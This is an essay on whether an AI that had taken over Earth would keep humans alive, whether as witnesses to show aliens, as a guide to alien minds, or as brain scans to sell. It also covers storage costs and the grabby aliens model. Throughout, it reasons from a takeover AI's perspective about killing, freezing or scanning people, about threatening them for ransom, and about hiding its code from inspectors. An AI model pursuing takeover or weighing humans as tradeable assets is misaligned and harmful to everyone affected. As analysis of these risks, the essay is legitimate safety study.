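### Could aliens tell survivors from re-creations?

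Miller and colleagues suggest that aliens could tell the difference if they had picked up signals from Earth or were watching it. The signals would be hard to receive from very far away. Sheikh and colleagues find that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, could detect the most powerful planetary radar from 12,000 light years away in an hour. From half a billion light years, aliens would need the collecting area of a dish roughly 8,500 kilometers wide, and the narrow radar beam would have to have pointed at them. Mobile phone networks leak radio waves in many directions, but detecting them from that distance would take a dish about 25 million kilometers wide, and understanding a conversation would take a far larger one.

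Even a perfect recording of human broadcasts would show only what people were like before the takeover. Aliens might use it to detect a clumsy imitation of humans, but the AI would have better records of human life than any distant listener. The descendants of real survivors might also match the broadcasts less closely than re-created people would, because their lineage would have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve or redesign itself, while the AI could make new humans who behaved exactly like people from the 2020s.

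A probe hidden in the solar system would be much more useful, because it could record the takeover and report it to its makers at the speed of light. There is no evidence of such a probe, but an AI might find it hard to rule out that one had ever been there. Even a small chance that the aliens it met had such a record could make it too risky to kill humans and fake their survival.

An AI that really kept humans alive could make its evidence more convincing by releasing it early. *believable promises*, an article about treaties between AIs, proposes a trail of evidence that would have been prohibitively hard to fake when it was made. This includes distributing checksums, short codes calculated from a file that stop matching it if anyone changes the file. An AI could broadcast checksums of its human archives every year after the takeover. Aliens who had recorded the broadcasts could later confirm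 that the AI had not rewritten the archives since, but not that the archives were accurate when written.

### Inspecting the AI instead of its history

Aliens may not need evidence about humans if they can examine the AI itself. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also from the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two AIs may be able to inspect each other's minds to check whether either would steal from the other. If that is too difficult, they might redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. They might also supervise the construction of a third AI that both trust to represent their interests.

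Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares building a third AI to a merger between companies. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger avoids some of these problems, but the people running the new company may not serve its owners well. Dai suggests merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because they could presumably design the new manager themselves.

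Game theorists study a simple version of mind inspection in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, players can sustain cooperation by submitting a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because it defects against anyone who submits a different program. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof, below a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If the length limit is high enough, two such programs cooperate, and neither can be exploited.

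These programs can see each other's full code, but aliens might not see all of the AI's. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that receive only partial information about each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency led to more cooperation. But they also prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, and players do not randomize, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game without transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual betrayal. Similarly, an AI that shows aliens its code has proved little unless they can confirm that this code controls its ships.

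Reading an opponent's code has also been difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models may be better at this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that models playing such games developed ways to analyze their opponents' code and adapt to it.

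Glass's own game is inspired by first contact between unequal civilizations. One player reads the other's strategy, written in ordinary English, and then either shares a prize or takes all of it. A language model works out what each strategy implies. Of nine strategies, the highest-scoring one shares only with players who would share with it. Players don't need a reputation, because others can read what they would do even if they have never acted before.

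One of the nine strategies, called Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares. This resembles judging an AI by how it treats harmless beings. In a simulation with strong selection, Chivalry survived and protected players who always share in about a fifth of runs from random starting populations. In the other runs, strategies that took from those players ended up with about two-thirds of the population.

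But even chivalrous aliens would not need living humans if they could read the AI's strategy. They would want to know how it would treat a harmless being now, so an AI that had exterminated its creators and later rewritten itself to be considerate would pass their test. However, Glass's players can read each other's strategies with certainty, and Glass warns that deliberate misrepresentation would change how the game works.

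### The danger of being inspected

An AI might refuse to let aliens examine it, because they could learn its goals, capabilities and weaknesses, and it might not know how powerful they were. *believable promises* compares the problem to sealed bids for a construction contract. A company that can predict its rival's bid can undercut it by a dollar, so competing AIs have reason not to reveal enough for others to emulate and predict them. A more advanced alien might also show the AI a false mind that the AI could not recognize as false. The main advantage of humans as evidence is that an AI can introduce aliens to them without revealing its own code.

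Building a third AI together would be less dangerous, because neither side would have to let the other inspect its whole mind. But each would still have to be truthful about its goals and understand the new design well enough to spot a trap. Each would also have to believe that the other had handed over all its forces and not hidden some in another galaxy.

Civilizations of similar strength would gain a lot from solving these problems, and they might agree on a limited inspection, for instance of the machines guarding their border. Much stronger aliens could demand full access as a condition of peace. Humans would matter most as evidence if neither side let the other inspect its systems, but aliens who distrusted any code the AI showed them would have the same reason to distrust any humans it showed them.

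The exceptions are aliens who have independent evidence, such as an archive of old light or a report from a hidden probe, or who can live among free humans long enough to notice inconsistencies. This gives humans only a small role, but the AI has to decide whether to keep them long before it knows which aliens it will meet. Even a small chance of meeting aliens who would detect a fake could protect humans. But if the aliens' trust were worth a thousand times less than in the earlier example, that chance would have to exceed one in ten.

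## Humans as a guide to how alien species think

Studying humans could help an AI prepare for aliens even if the aliens could not check how it had treated its creators. Humans would be its only example of an evolved species that had built a superintelligence, and if it killed everyone, it might lose some of what it could learn from them.

### The 2012 exchange

Commenters on LessWrong argued about this in 2012 under *Wanted the AIs will need humans arguments*, a post that asked for examples of the claim that AIs would need humans and therefore spare them. The poster, who was preparing a survey of responses to AI risk, wanted arguments that killing humans would destroy something irreplaceable, not arguments that AIs would gain more by trading with them.

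One commenter proposed that many superintelligences would preserve their history and study their own origins intensely to work out what forms aliens might take. Even an AI that wanted only gold atoms would have this reason to do so. The commenter did not claim that every superintelligence would do this, or even 99% of those that people were likely to build.

Another commenter agreed about the motive but expected it to use only a tiny part of an interstellar civilization's resources, and pointed out that the motive would not protect the lifespan or quality of life of whoever the AI studied. Someone asked whether the share would be so small because a sphere's surface grows more slowly than its volume. The reply instead gave the simpler reason that each extra unit of resources put into modeling aliens would bring fewer insights, and fewer still that the AI could act on.

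The next objection was that one generation of humans, a very short time for an AI, should yield more than enough data. The proponent thought the study could last billions of years, because aliens might threaten the AI's existence and humans were a deep clue to them that would be hard to exhaust. A critic replied that even if humans were an inexhaustible clue, keeping them would have to be a better use of the next unit of resources than anything else the AI could think of. The critic added that if AIs tend to replace their creators, other AIs would be an even better clue to aliens, and they can vary far more than humans do.

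Critics also suggested four sources that might be better or cheaper than human history:

- AIs and their history, which the AI would have anyway.
- New life forms, which the AI could design to test a particular hypothesis.
- Existing non-human life, which shows how biological evolution works as well as humans do.
- A few humans that the AI raised or simulated, which would let it try many scenarios instead of studying the single one that happened.

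The proponent admitted having some doubt about the whole argument and agreed that human history would matter less once the AI had met advanced aliens. But lost history cannot be replaced, and an AI that studied only non-human life would miss some of the most interesting parts of its own origin. The proponent also expected AIs to keep a large part of Earth's ecosystem, for the same reasons the critics had given for studying it.

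The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an AI could decide not to destroy its only example of a species that built an AI and still not need all eight billion people.

A better reason for a very long study is that the AI may later invent tools that can learn more from the same subject. The quagga, a kind of zebra, died out in 1883. About a century later, biologists recovered DNA from a museum skin and used it to work out how the quagga was related to living zebras. The people who stuffed the animal did not know it held this information. But the biologists did their work without a living quagga, so an AI might not need living humans either. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, another page from the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI that values its history could keep preserved brains or a digital file instead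 of living humans.

### What one species can teach about others

Suppose the AI wants to estimate some trait that it can measure on a scale, such as how patient intelligent species are on average. Species differ from one another, and individuals differ within each species. Statisticians measure such differences by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Let τ² be the variance between species and σ² the variance among humans. If the AI studies n humans and takes their average as its estimate for intelligent species in general, its expected squared error is

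τ² + σ²/n

The first term accounts for the possibility that humans are an unusual species, and the second for the possibility that the people the AI studied are unusual humans. Studying more people shrinks only the second term.

Suppose individual humans typically differ from the human average by 10 points, so σ² is 100. The table shows the AI's expected squared error if species typically differ from the average species by 20 points, and if they differ by 1 point.

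| Humans studied | Species differ by 20 points (τ² = 400) | Species differ by 1 point (τ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 101 |
| 100 | 401 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 400.01 | 1.01 |
| 8 billion | Just over 400 | Just over 1 |

If species differ a lot, the AI learns almost everything it can from the first hundred people it studies. More people help at first if species differ very little, but the gain from going beyond ten thousand is still tiny. Studying all eight billion would be worthwhile only if species differed from one another about 90,000 times less than individual humans do.

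The AI would do worse at predicting one particular alien species, because that species may be unusual too, which adds another τ² to the squared error. With 10,000 humans and large differences between species, the squared error would be about 800, so the AI would typically be wrong by about 28 points.

A second intelligent species would help much more than additional humans. If the AI averaged one human and one member of an unrelated species that varied as much as humans do, its estimate for intelligent species in general would have a squared error of half of 500, or 250, which is lower than if it averaged every person alive.

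Studying humans also can't show the AI how much species differ, so an AI that knew only humans would not know which column of the table applied. Other animals on Earth could help. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a simple worm-like creature, so octopuses evolved problem-solving largely independently. Crows became clever separately from apes. Both show how far clever animals can diverge, although neither has built an AI and both share more history with humans than any alien would.

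The formula leaves out how behavior changes with circumstances, which the AI could learn better from humans than from octopuses. People have lived in thousands of societies, from bands of foragers to empires, so the AI could study how they behave when food is scarce or neighbors are dangerous, then apply what it learned to aliens whose circumstances it could guess. This is a better reason to study many people over a long period, because new societies might try things that no earlier one had. But aliens might respond to scarcity or danger differently from humans, and the AI could not find that out by studying more human societies.

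### Simulating the human past

Turchin suggests in *Message to Any Future AI* that the AI could simulate the human past to estimate how likely its own development had been and which types of alien AI it should expect to meet. It could also look for a numerical answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in a universe with so many planets. Turchin argues that the AI may need humans for these simulations, and that the work would be harder if it had destroyed humanity early on.

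The AI might simulate Earth from 1900 onward many times, with small random changes each time. Each run would continue until somebody built a superintelligence or civilization collapsed, and the AI would record what each superintelligence wanted. If 700 of 1,000 runs produced a superintelligence, the AI would estimate that a human-like species with the technology of 1900 has a 70% chance of building one, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. A million runs would cut that margin to about 0.05 points.

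But every simulation would start with humans, so the AI would only get a more precise estimate for one species, as it would by studying another billion people. To learn about others, it would have to restart evolution from a much earlier point, or invent species with different bodies, lifespans and ways of raising their young. The AI could then test the simulator against human history. If the simulator could not reproduce what happened on Earth, the AI would have little reason to trust its results for a planet nobody had seen.

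Living people could help with that test. The AI could predict how a group of people would react to something new, then expose them to it and correct the simulator where the prediction was wrong. It would need people most while its simulations were poor. One commenter in the 2012 exchange expected a sufficiently powerful AI to simulate its history down to individual minds as a normal part of its thinking. An AI that could do this accurately would have little left to learn by watching real people.

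The simulations would be less useful for the Fermi paradox. They could show whether industrial civilizations usually destroy themselves or go on to build AIs that spread through space, but not how often life begins or becomes intelligent, because both had already happened by 1900. Microbes and old rocks would be better evidence than humans about the origin of life.

### Which human traits might recur

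Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. None of this depends on DNA, carbon or a planet like Earth. Natural selection is also the only known process that can produce complex, apparently purposeful structures without a designer, so any complex alien either evolved by natural selection or had an ancestor or maker that did. Nautilus' *Life Beyond Human Has to Play by the Rules* (2021) presents a zoologist's case for the same conclusion.

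Shared evolutionary pressures might also produce shared motives. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) suggests that an intelligent alien could well have motives related to food, temperature, injury, disease, predators or offspring. Members of a social species might be loyal to their group and resent those who benefit from others' work without contributing. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* points to further work, including the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum's book *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020) and a 2017 paper by Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller. Todd and Miller ask whether evolution everywhere produces similar ways of searching for what is useful, avoiding what is harmful and signaling to others.

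Biologists disagree about how repeatable evolution is. Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life restarted from an early point, nothing like humans would probably appear. Simon Conway Morris replied that something like human intelligence was to be expected, because unrelated species often evolve the same solutions (convergent evolution). Eyes or similar organs have evolved at least 40 times on Earth, while human language and advanced technology have appeared only once.

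An experiment with bacteria gives some support to both sides. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations from the same strain and kept them in identical conditions. All twelve evolved larger cells and faster growth. Every flask also contained citrate, but only one population evolved the ability to feed on it in the presence of oxygen, and this took more than 30,000 generations. When Lenski's team restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability sometimes evolved again, but mostly from later samples, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations.

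Any aliens who built starships or an AI must be able to learn, make tools, pass on knowledge and cooperate in large numbers, because such work requires it. The AI could work this out without studying humans or settling the whole debate. At the other extreme, the human liking for music or spicy food may be an accident of our species' history. If so, the AI would be misled by expecting aliens to share it.

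Humans would be most informative about traits that theory cannot predict. Game theory, for example, shows that a society can sustain cooperation in several ways, but it often cannot predict which one a society will adopt. Humans sometimes punish cheats even when doing so harms them, keep promises to strangers, and rush to build dangerous technology because they fear a rival will build it first. If the AI had no other examples, seeing a species that did these things and also built a superintelligence should make it somewhat more confident that others do too, though a single example is limited evidence.

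Aliens could differ from humans in what counts as an individual. A worker termite shares about half its genes with a sibling, the same as with its own offspring, so it can pass on as many copies of its genes by helping the queen breed as by having its own offspring. The cells of a human body go further and don't reproduce independently at all. On another planet, evolution might have joined whole termite-like colonies into a larger organism, with each colony specializing in one task.

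If an alien species that built an AI were like termites, its members might have no personal ambitions. Studying termites would then prepare an AI from Earth better than studying human history. An AI that relied on human history might try to bribe one faction to betray the others when there were no factions.

### If the visitor is a machine

The aliens an AI meets may themselves be machines. The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines* reports the astronomer Seth Shostak's view that a species that builds intelligent machines will inevitably build some smarter than itself. He told Curiosmos that the aliens people discover will probably be AIs, because machines can design better machines much faster than biological intelligence can evolve. Machines would also be better suited to journeys lasting millions of years.

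Humans are a much less useful guide to an alien AI than to an evolved alien. The Hot Air piece argues that an AI's motives can be far less humanlike than those of a "green scaly space alien", because the alien evolved, like humans. To predict an alien AI from humans, the AI from Earth would have to infer what the alien AI's creators were like and then what kind of AI they made.

An AI could use humans to infer what alien species are like, and then infer the goals of the AIs those species build, but each inference loses information. Suppose that studying humans explains 20% of the variation among species that build AIs, and that perfect knowledge of a species would explain 10% of the variation in the goals of the AIs it might build. If the relationships are roughly linear and humans provide no other evidence about alien AIs, studying humans explains 20% of 10%, or 2%, of the variation in alien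 AIs' goals.

The second figure could be much higher if the alien AI did what its creators wanted. If they had told it to protect their home world, it might still be guarding that world long after they died out. An AI from Earth that understood why evolved beings care about a home world would know not to mine it. An AI also has reason to keep its goals unchanged, because a future version with different goals would stop working towards the present ones. Its creators' wishes could therefore still matter after hundreds of millions of years, although copies might drift from the original.

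Knowing the creators would help less if the alien AI had escaped their control. Its goals might still reflect what they had trained it to do, but the connection could be hard to interpret, and the goals could be far from what the creators intended. Similarly, humans like sweet things because sugar was a valuable and fairly scarce source of energy for their ancestors. Someone who knew what those ancestors ate might have guessed that their descendants would like sugar, but would have struggled to predict diet soda, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy.

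The AI from Earth could predict other things about an alien AI without knowing anything about its creators. Whatever its goals, the alien AI would probably want energy, materials and protection from attack, just as the AI from Earth would. It would be harder to predict what the alien AI would accept in trade and whether it would keep an agreement once it became stronger.

Turchin suggests that AIs might resemble humans, either because the human mind is especially effective or because people build AIs by copying human brains. If alien AIs were humanlike because that design works best, humans would be a better guide to them. But the AI from Earth would then probably be humanlike too, and it could learn about alien AIs by examining itself.

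*What can we say about the cosmic host* compares the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, because neither field has yet been able to experiment on its subject. A superintelligence, however, could experiment on other AIs. It could train thousands of them under different conditions and see what goals they developed, though it would have to keep them from becoming rivals.

Humans could still contribute to those experiments. Earth would be the only place where the AI could compare what a species had wanted with what its AI turned out to want. The AI could repeat its own training with different instructions, or with creators who were less patient or more afraid of one another, to see how the results changed. It would need its training data, records of the decisions people had made and a good model of how they judged its answers. A few thousand people might help it build that model, but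 it would have little need for them once the model worked.

Humans would also become less informative each time the AI met another species. Suppose it had already studied many members of each of ten unrelated species. With the larger difference between species in the earlier example, its squared error in estimating the average species would be about 40. Adding humans as an eleventh species would reduce the error only to about 36, and the AI could do that using what it had already learned from people, even if none were still alive.

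## Living people, stored copies and trade with aliens

An AI that had nothing left to learn from humans might still be able to sell them. In 2022, Nate Soares described how an AI about to kill everyone might first scan people's brains and save the scans, in case it later met an advanced civilization willing to pay for them in paperclips. Friendly buyers might run the scans and give the restored people a small part of their own territory to live in. Soares thinks humans with a friendly AI might do the same for another species if they met a machine that had wiped out its makers.

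He does not count this as a deal between humans and the AI. Humans would have lost the Earth and everything else within reach, and what happened to them next would depend on how competent and compassionate the aliens were.

Greenblatt is more hopeful. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he lists payment by aliens the AI meets as one reason it might keep people alive. He argues that a tiny fraction of powerful beings could pay enough if they spent a meaningful share of their resources on rescuing humans, even if most have better uses for their wealth.

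### What aliens would pay for

The prospect of a sale protects living people only if some buyer would pay more for them than for scans. In the earlier example, the difference in price would have to exceed one ten-millionth of everything the AI will ever control. A rich buyer might easily pay that. One ten-millionth of the world's yearly economic output is about $12 million. India spends more than that each year on protecting living tigers, and a collection of frozen tiger cells would attract much less money.

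But living tigers are worth more than stored tiger cells partly because nobody can reliably turn the cells back into tigers. Aliens who could rebuild a person from a scan might see little difference between the scan and a living person.

Compassionate aliens would also struggle to hold out for living people. To protect people during a takeover, they would need a reputation for refusing to pay for scans. But they would meet the AI long after the takeover. If it had only scans by then, refusing to buy them would save nobody, and the kinder the aliens were, the harder they would find it to leave those people in storage. An AI that foresaw this would expect a good price for scans and have less reason to keep anyone alive. Governments that promise never to pay ransoms face a similar problem.

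Scans would also be awkward to sell. The AI could sell scans of the same person to many buyers, but the first buyer could give copies away for free, so the AI might have only one chance to charge a high price. Buyers also could not be sure that the AI had deleted its own copies, so they might rescue one copy of a person and leave a thousand behind.

### Whether a scanned person has survived

In a reply to Greenblatt, Soares doubted that a sale to aliens was likely because it was "somewhat specific and narrow". He also expected most versions of it to include a step that most people would call death. The AI might sell several copies of the same person. A copy might first wake up in an alien zoo billions of years from now, or the aliens might distort its mind before restoring it. Soares is willing to acknowledge the possibility, but he thinks it too exotic to mention every time he warns people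 that AI could kill them.

Greenblatt's estimates of deaths depend on which scans he counts as deaths. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he counts a scan made without consent as a death if the person would still object after thinking it over, whether to the scan itself or to what happens to them afterwards. He does not count a scan as a death if the person agreed beforehand or would come to accept it. When a commenter pointed out that an AI could keep scans paused while it waited for a buyer, he agreed that a scan nobody ever runs is a death. But he expects AIs to run the scans, because this would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough.

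That may be true of an AI with a slight liking for people. An indifferent AI that kept scans only to sell them would have no reason to run them before it found a buyer, and it might never find one.

### What a living population adds

Stored copies are most useful for study. An AI that could run a scan could start the same person a thousand times from the same moment, changing one thing each time, which is impossible with a living person. It could also put copies together in new societies and see what customs they developed. Living people would also develop new customs, but the AI would have to wait for each generation to grow up. Living people would be better for study only while the AI could not run scans or suspected that its scans left out something important.

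Whether living people or stored copies would be worth more in trade depends on the buyer. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that some aliens might pay extra for a humanity that had never stopped living and had a whole star system to itself. Others might prefer an untouched copy from the time of the takeover to a community that had spent millions of years developing in poor conditions. Aliens with only an intellectual interest in humans might be content with a copy. The commenter argued that scans leave more options open, because the AI could rebuild people and even their solar system on request, and would lose only the buyers who insisted on uninterrupted human life.

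Greenblatt replied that he expected much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to respect their preferences, and that many people would not want to be scanned without being asked. He also said he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans almost as bad as killing them. The commenter was less sure that aliens would care what humans wanted, and guessed that they would treat human choices more like people treat the choices of trees than those of dogs.

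A living society matters most as evidence that the AI can be trusted. A stored scan shows only that the AI scanned someone. That person's memories stop at the scan, so if restored, they could describe the takeover but nothing the AI did later. Unless the AI edited those memories, they might even count against it, since someone it had seized for scanning would remember that.

Members of a living society would know how the AI had behaved since the takeover only if that society had continued the whole time. If the AI stored everyone for a hundred million years and restored them shortly before contact, they could report only that it behaved well when it was expecting visitors.

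### What storage would take

The best basis for estimating how much data a brain scan would produce is a map of a tiny piece of mouse brain. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* (2025) describes how teams cut the tissue into ultra-thin slices and imaged them with electron microscopes. The map contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, the connections between neurons, and takes up 1.6 petabytes. According to MICrONS Explorer, the website for the data, the piece measured 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimeters, or about one cubic millimeter.

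A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so a scan at the same level of detail would take about 1.9 zettabytes (1.9 × 10²¹ bytes). Kumar, Waisberg and colleagues also expect a map of a human brain to reach zettabytes (*Overcoming Neuroanatomical Mapping and Computational Barriers in Human Brain Synaptic Architecture*, 2025). Brain scans of eight billion people would take about 1.5 × 10³¹ bytes.

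DNA is one of the densest storage materials tested. In 2017 Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski reported a method that stores 215 petabytes per gram. At that density, one person's scan would weigh about 9 kilograms, several times as much as the brain. Keeping the brain would therefore save space until the AI compressed the data or found a denser material.

The AI could store much less data if it needed only the wiring. Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped* reports about 150 million synapses in a cubic millimeter of human cortex. That is roughly a millionth of a brain, which suggests a whole brain has about 150 trillion synapses. If the AI used 100 bytes per synapse to record its size and which cells it joined, a whole brain would take about 15 petabytes.

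The table compares these options with a space station in which everyone has an apartment. Turchin estimates that the station would take about 1,000 cubic kilometers of material.

| What the AI keeps | Per person | Eight billion people, as a solid cube |
|---|---|---|
| List of synapses, in DNA | 0.07 grams | 7 meters on a side |
| Preserved brain | 1.2 liters | 210 meters on a side |
| Full scan, in DNA | 9 kilograms | 350 meters on a side |
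| Living person in a space station | 125 cubic meters of material | 10 kilometers on a side |

The station would use about 100,000 times as much material as the preserved brains, but still only a billionth of the Earth's mass. Living people also need energy, repairs and guards for as long as they live, whereas a preserved brain in permanent shadow in the outer solar system would stay cold without refrigeration.

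Greenblatt thinks the material hardly matters to a patient AI. In either case, the AI mainly loses time at the start, while it rounds people up to scan them or put them in shelters, and he expects the two delays to be similar. If so, copying everyone would save the AI much less than the table suggests. But it could scan a few thousand people and let the rest die, avoiding most of the delay and still having something to study or sell.

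A list of synapses might also leave out too much. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the MICrONS Consortium (2025) recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, to relate the wiring to what the cells did. Nobody has recorded the activity of a whole human brain in that detail, and a dead brain has none to record. An AI that was unsure what information a copy needed would have reason to keep the original tissue, or the person, until it had run some copies successfully.

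Preserved tissue would not last forever. It contains a little radioactive potassium, which would slowly damage it from within even if the AI shielded it from cosmic rays. Digital copies would last longer because the AI could compare several of them and correct the errors. An AI storing brains for hundreds of millions of years would probably want to turn them into data eventually, but it could wait until it had plenty of computers and energy.

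### Preservation and scanning in 2026

People can already preserve the fine structure of a large brain. Future Timeline (2026) describes how a team associated with the American company Nectome preserved whole pig brains, including the neurons and synapses. The team used chemicals called aldehydes to fix the tissue in place, then added an antifreeze to prevent ice from forming as it cooled. They did not recover any activity or memories. Because aldehydes bind proteins together, the brain cannot simply come back to life. Someone would have to read its structure and either run it on a computer or build a new brain.

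Nectome now wants to offer the procedure to terminally ill volunteers in Oregon. Hoodline (2026) reports that the company must begin within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping. Another method works on brains already removed and fixed in aldehydes, but *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* reports that in tests the antifreeze took about ten months to soak through a human brain.

Preservation can also work in worse conditions, though less well. *Honey, I shrunk the brain* discusses a man whose brain was short of oxygen for two days before he died and whose preservation began three hours after death. Samples stored in liquid nitrogen for four years had shrunk severely, but researchers could still identify synapses in them.

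Freezing a brain without aldehydes might one day allow it to be revived directly. IFLScience reports that researchers cooled a whole mouse brain into a glass-like solid, rewarmed it and recovered electrical activity, the first time anyone has done this with a whole brain. They are still a long way from doing the same with a larger mammal.

Scanning is much further behind. *See a map of the male fruit fly brain* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presents a map of the fly's brain and the rest of its central nervous system, which together have fewer than 200,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. A 2023 report described in Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Checking the results by hand would cost another $7–21 billion.

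The cost of mapping a neuron is falling quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) puts it at about $16,000 in 1986 and projects about $1 by 2030, with a budget of $100 billion for a whole human brain. But a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so 20 microscopes working at the 2023 rate would take about 12,000 years to image a human brain.

### Would the AI have to keep people alive until it could scan them?

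In an online debate with a critic, Turchin argued that an AI's gain from killing people would be very high during its takeover and still high while it was building a Dyson swarm and could use the Earth's atoms. He estimates that the gain would fall to about a trillionth once the swarm was finished, because the AI would then gain only the sunlight that would otherwise reach the Earth, and to about 10⁻³⁵ for an AI that controlled a galaxy.

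Scanning people would take a lot of resources for a young AI, so Turchin thinks it might have to keep them alive until it had grown. By the time it could easily scan them, it would have little use for their atoms and so less reason to kill them. He suggests encouraging young AIs to avoid irreversible actions until they understand what humans might be worth.

The critic thinks the AI should care about how much it could do with the resources, not what share of its total they are. A galaxy-sized AI would know better how to use the same atoms than a smaller one, so sparing people might mean giving up more in absolute terms. The critic would expect it to store a few yottabytes of human genomes and brain maps and let everyone die. A yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, enough for full scans of about 500 people or lists of synapses for nearly 70 million. The archive could therefore hold only a sample of humanity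 unless the AI found a much more compact format.

The critic also pointed out that the AI does not need to scan brains immediately, because freezing or chemically preserving them should take far fewer resources than housing people in space. Turchin's argument is weak here. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page offers chemical preservation for $45,000, most of which pays for getting staff to the patient quickly. Preserving everyone at that price would cost about $360 trillion, or three years of the world's economic output, but an AI that controlled the planet would not need to pay for that travel.

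If a machine took a full day to preserve one person, about 22 million machines could preserve everyone within a year. The world makes more than four times that many motor vehicles annually. Scanning everyone within a year at the 2023 rate would take about two quadrillion electron microscopes. A young AI might therefore have to wait a long time to scan people, but it could preserve them in the meantime.

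The AI might still wait, because it would need some industry before it could build the machines, and it would not know whether preserved brains held enough information until it had restored a few. Either problem could give people a reprieve, but only until the AI solved it. An AI that wanted only a sample might not wait at all, since it could preserve ten thousand people with existing equipment and carry on with the takeover.

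Turchin does not regard mass freezing as a good outcome. He wants people to commit in advance to treating an AI as unfriendly if it merely freezes all humans. Aliens could adopt the same rule, but they would have to resist buying the frozen people.

### How the survivors might live

An AI that kept people alive would choose how many to keep and what their lives were like. For study, it might keep a few thousand people in each of several enclosures, with different food, rulers or languages in each. For trade, it might breed whatever kind of human it expected aliens to like. Only an AI that needed convincing witnesses would have a selfish reason to make people free.

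Having one's mind changed may be worse than being confined. An AI could make people docile or delighted with their captivity, which would make them easier to guard. Greenblatt counts such a change as equivalent to death if it happens without informed consent and turns someone into a very different person. Aliens who bought the altered people might be unable to change them back, because the AI might not have kept a record of what they were like before.

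Simulating history for research could be even worse. The two world wars killed roughly 90 million people. If an AI simulated the twentieth century a million times, the wars were as deadly in every run, and the simulated people were conscious, about 90 trillion of them would die in those wars. The AI could stop each run before the fighting started, but it would have no reason to if the fighting affected who built AI first.

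Aliens who care about humans could make things worse for people. If they would offer something to rescue people from a mediocre life, they might offer more to rescue them from torture, and the AI could create the torture to get the better offer. Greenblatt mentions such threats as one way a takeover could end in something worse than death, though he thinks an AI is unlikely to want to harm people. People would be best protected if aliens had a firm policy of never giving in to such threats. Soares thinks agents that reason well would adopt this policy, because giving in invites more threats. However, an AI that misjudged the aliens might still threaten people, and aliens who kept to their policy would then have to let it carry out the threat.

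Some people would prefer death even to the milder possibilities. A commenter on Greenblatt's post suggested that many religious people who expect their souls to live on would rather die than have an AI upload them and trade them to aliens for a zoo. Yudkowsky and Soares also think survival at an AI's mercy would probably go badly. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they compare it to drinking poison in the hope that a brilliant doctor will find a cure that leaves you merely paralyzed from the neck down.

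Many people who live in cramped or unfree conditions still want to go on living, and a space station run by an indifferent AI could be more comfortable than most places humans have lived. Whether living there was worse than extinction would depend partly on whether residents could choose to die. An AI that wanted people as free witnesses could allow it. An AI that kept people to trade would lose something it hoped to sell each time someone died, and it could replace that person with a copy that had never chosen to die.

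## How far off encounters are in the grabby aliens model

An AI would have to meet aliens before it could use humans as witnesses, as a guide to alien minds or as something to sell. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate of how long that would take. It models grabby civilizations, which expand fast, visibly change the space they occupy and stop new civilizations from arising there. If a grabby civilization started from Earth soon, it would probably meet another in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

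The grabby aliens model builds on earlier models by S. Jay Olson, which *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) describes. In Olson's models, civilizations start at rare points in space and time, and the ambitious ones spread outward in spheres. Hanson and his co-authors replaced Olson's fairly complex function for how often civilizations start at different dates with a simpler formula based on how life evolves, which makes the model easier to understand and apply.

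### Why humans seem early

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, and the smallest stars will shine for trillions of years. If planets around those stars can support life, nearly all of the time in which intelligent species could appear is still to come.

Hard steps make this more surprising. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so unlikely that, on average, it would take longer to happen than a planet stays habitable. The origin of life and the appearance of language are possible examples. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that life has to get through several hard steps in sequence before it produces a species like ours.

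Suppose a planet needs two hard steps, each of which takes 100 billion years on average. If the planet is habitable for 5 billion years, each step has about a one in 20 chance of happening in that time. Both happen in about one case in 400, and in the right order in half of those, so the chance of success is one in 800. If the planet is habitable for 10 billion years, the chance is one in 200. Doubling the time quadruples the chance, a factor of 2². With n hard steps, the chance is proportional to the time to the power n.

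Cancer researchers have used the same mathematics since 1953, because a cell usually needs several unlikely mutations, typically six or seven in humans, before it becomes cancerous.

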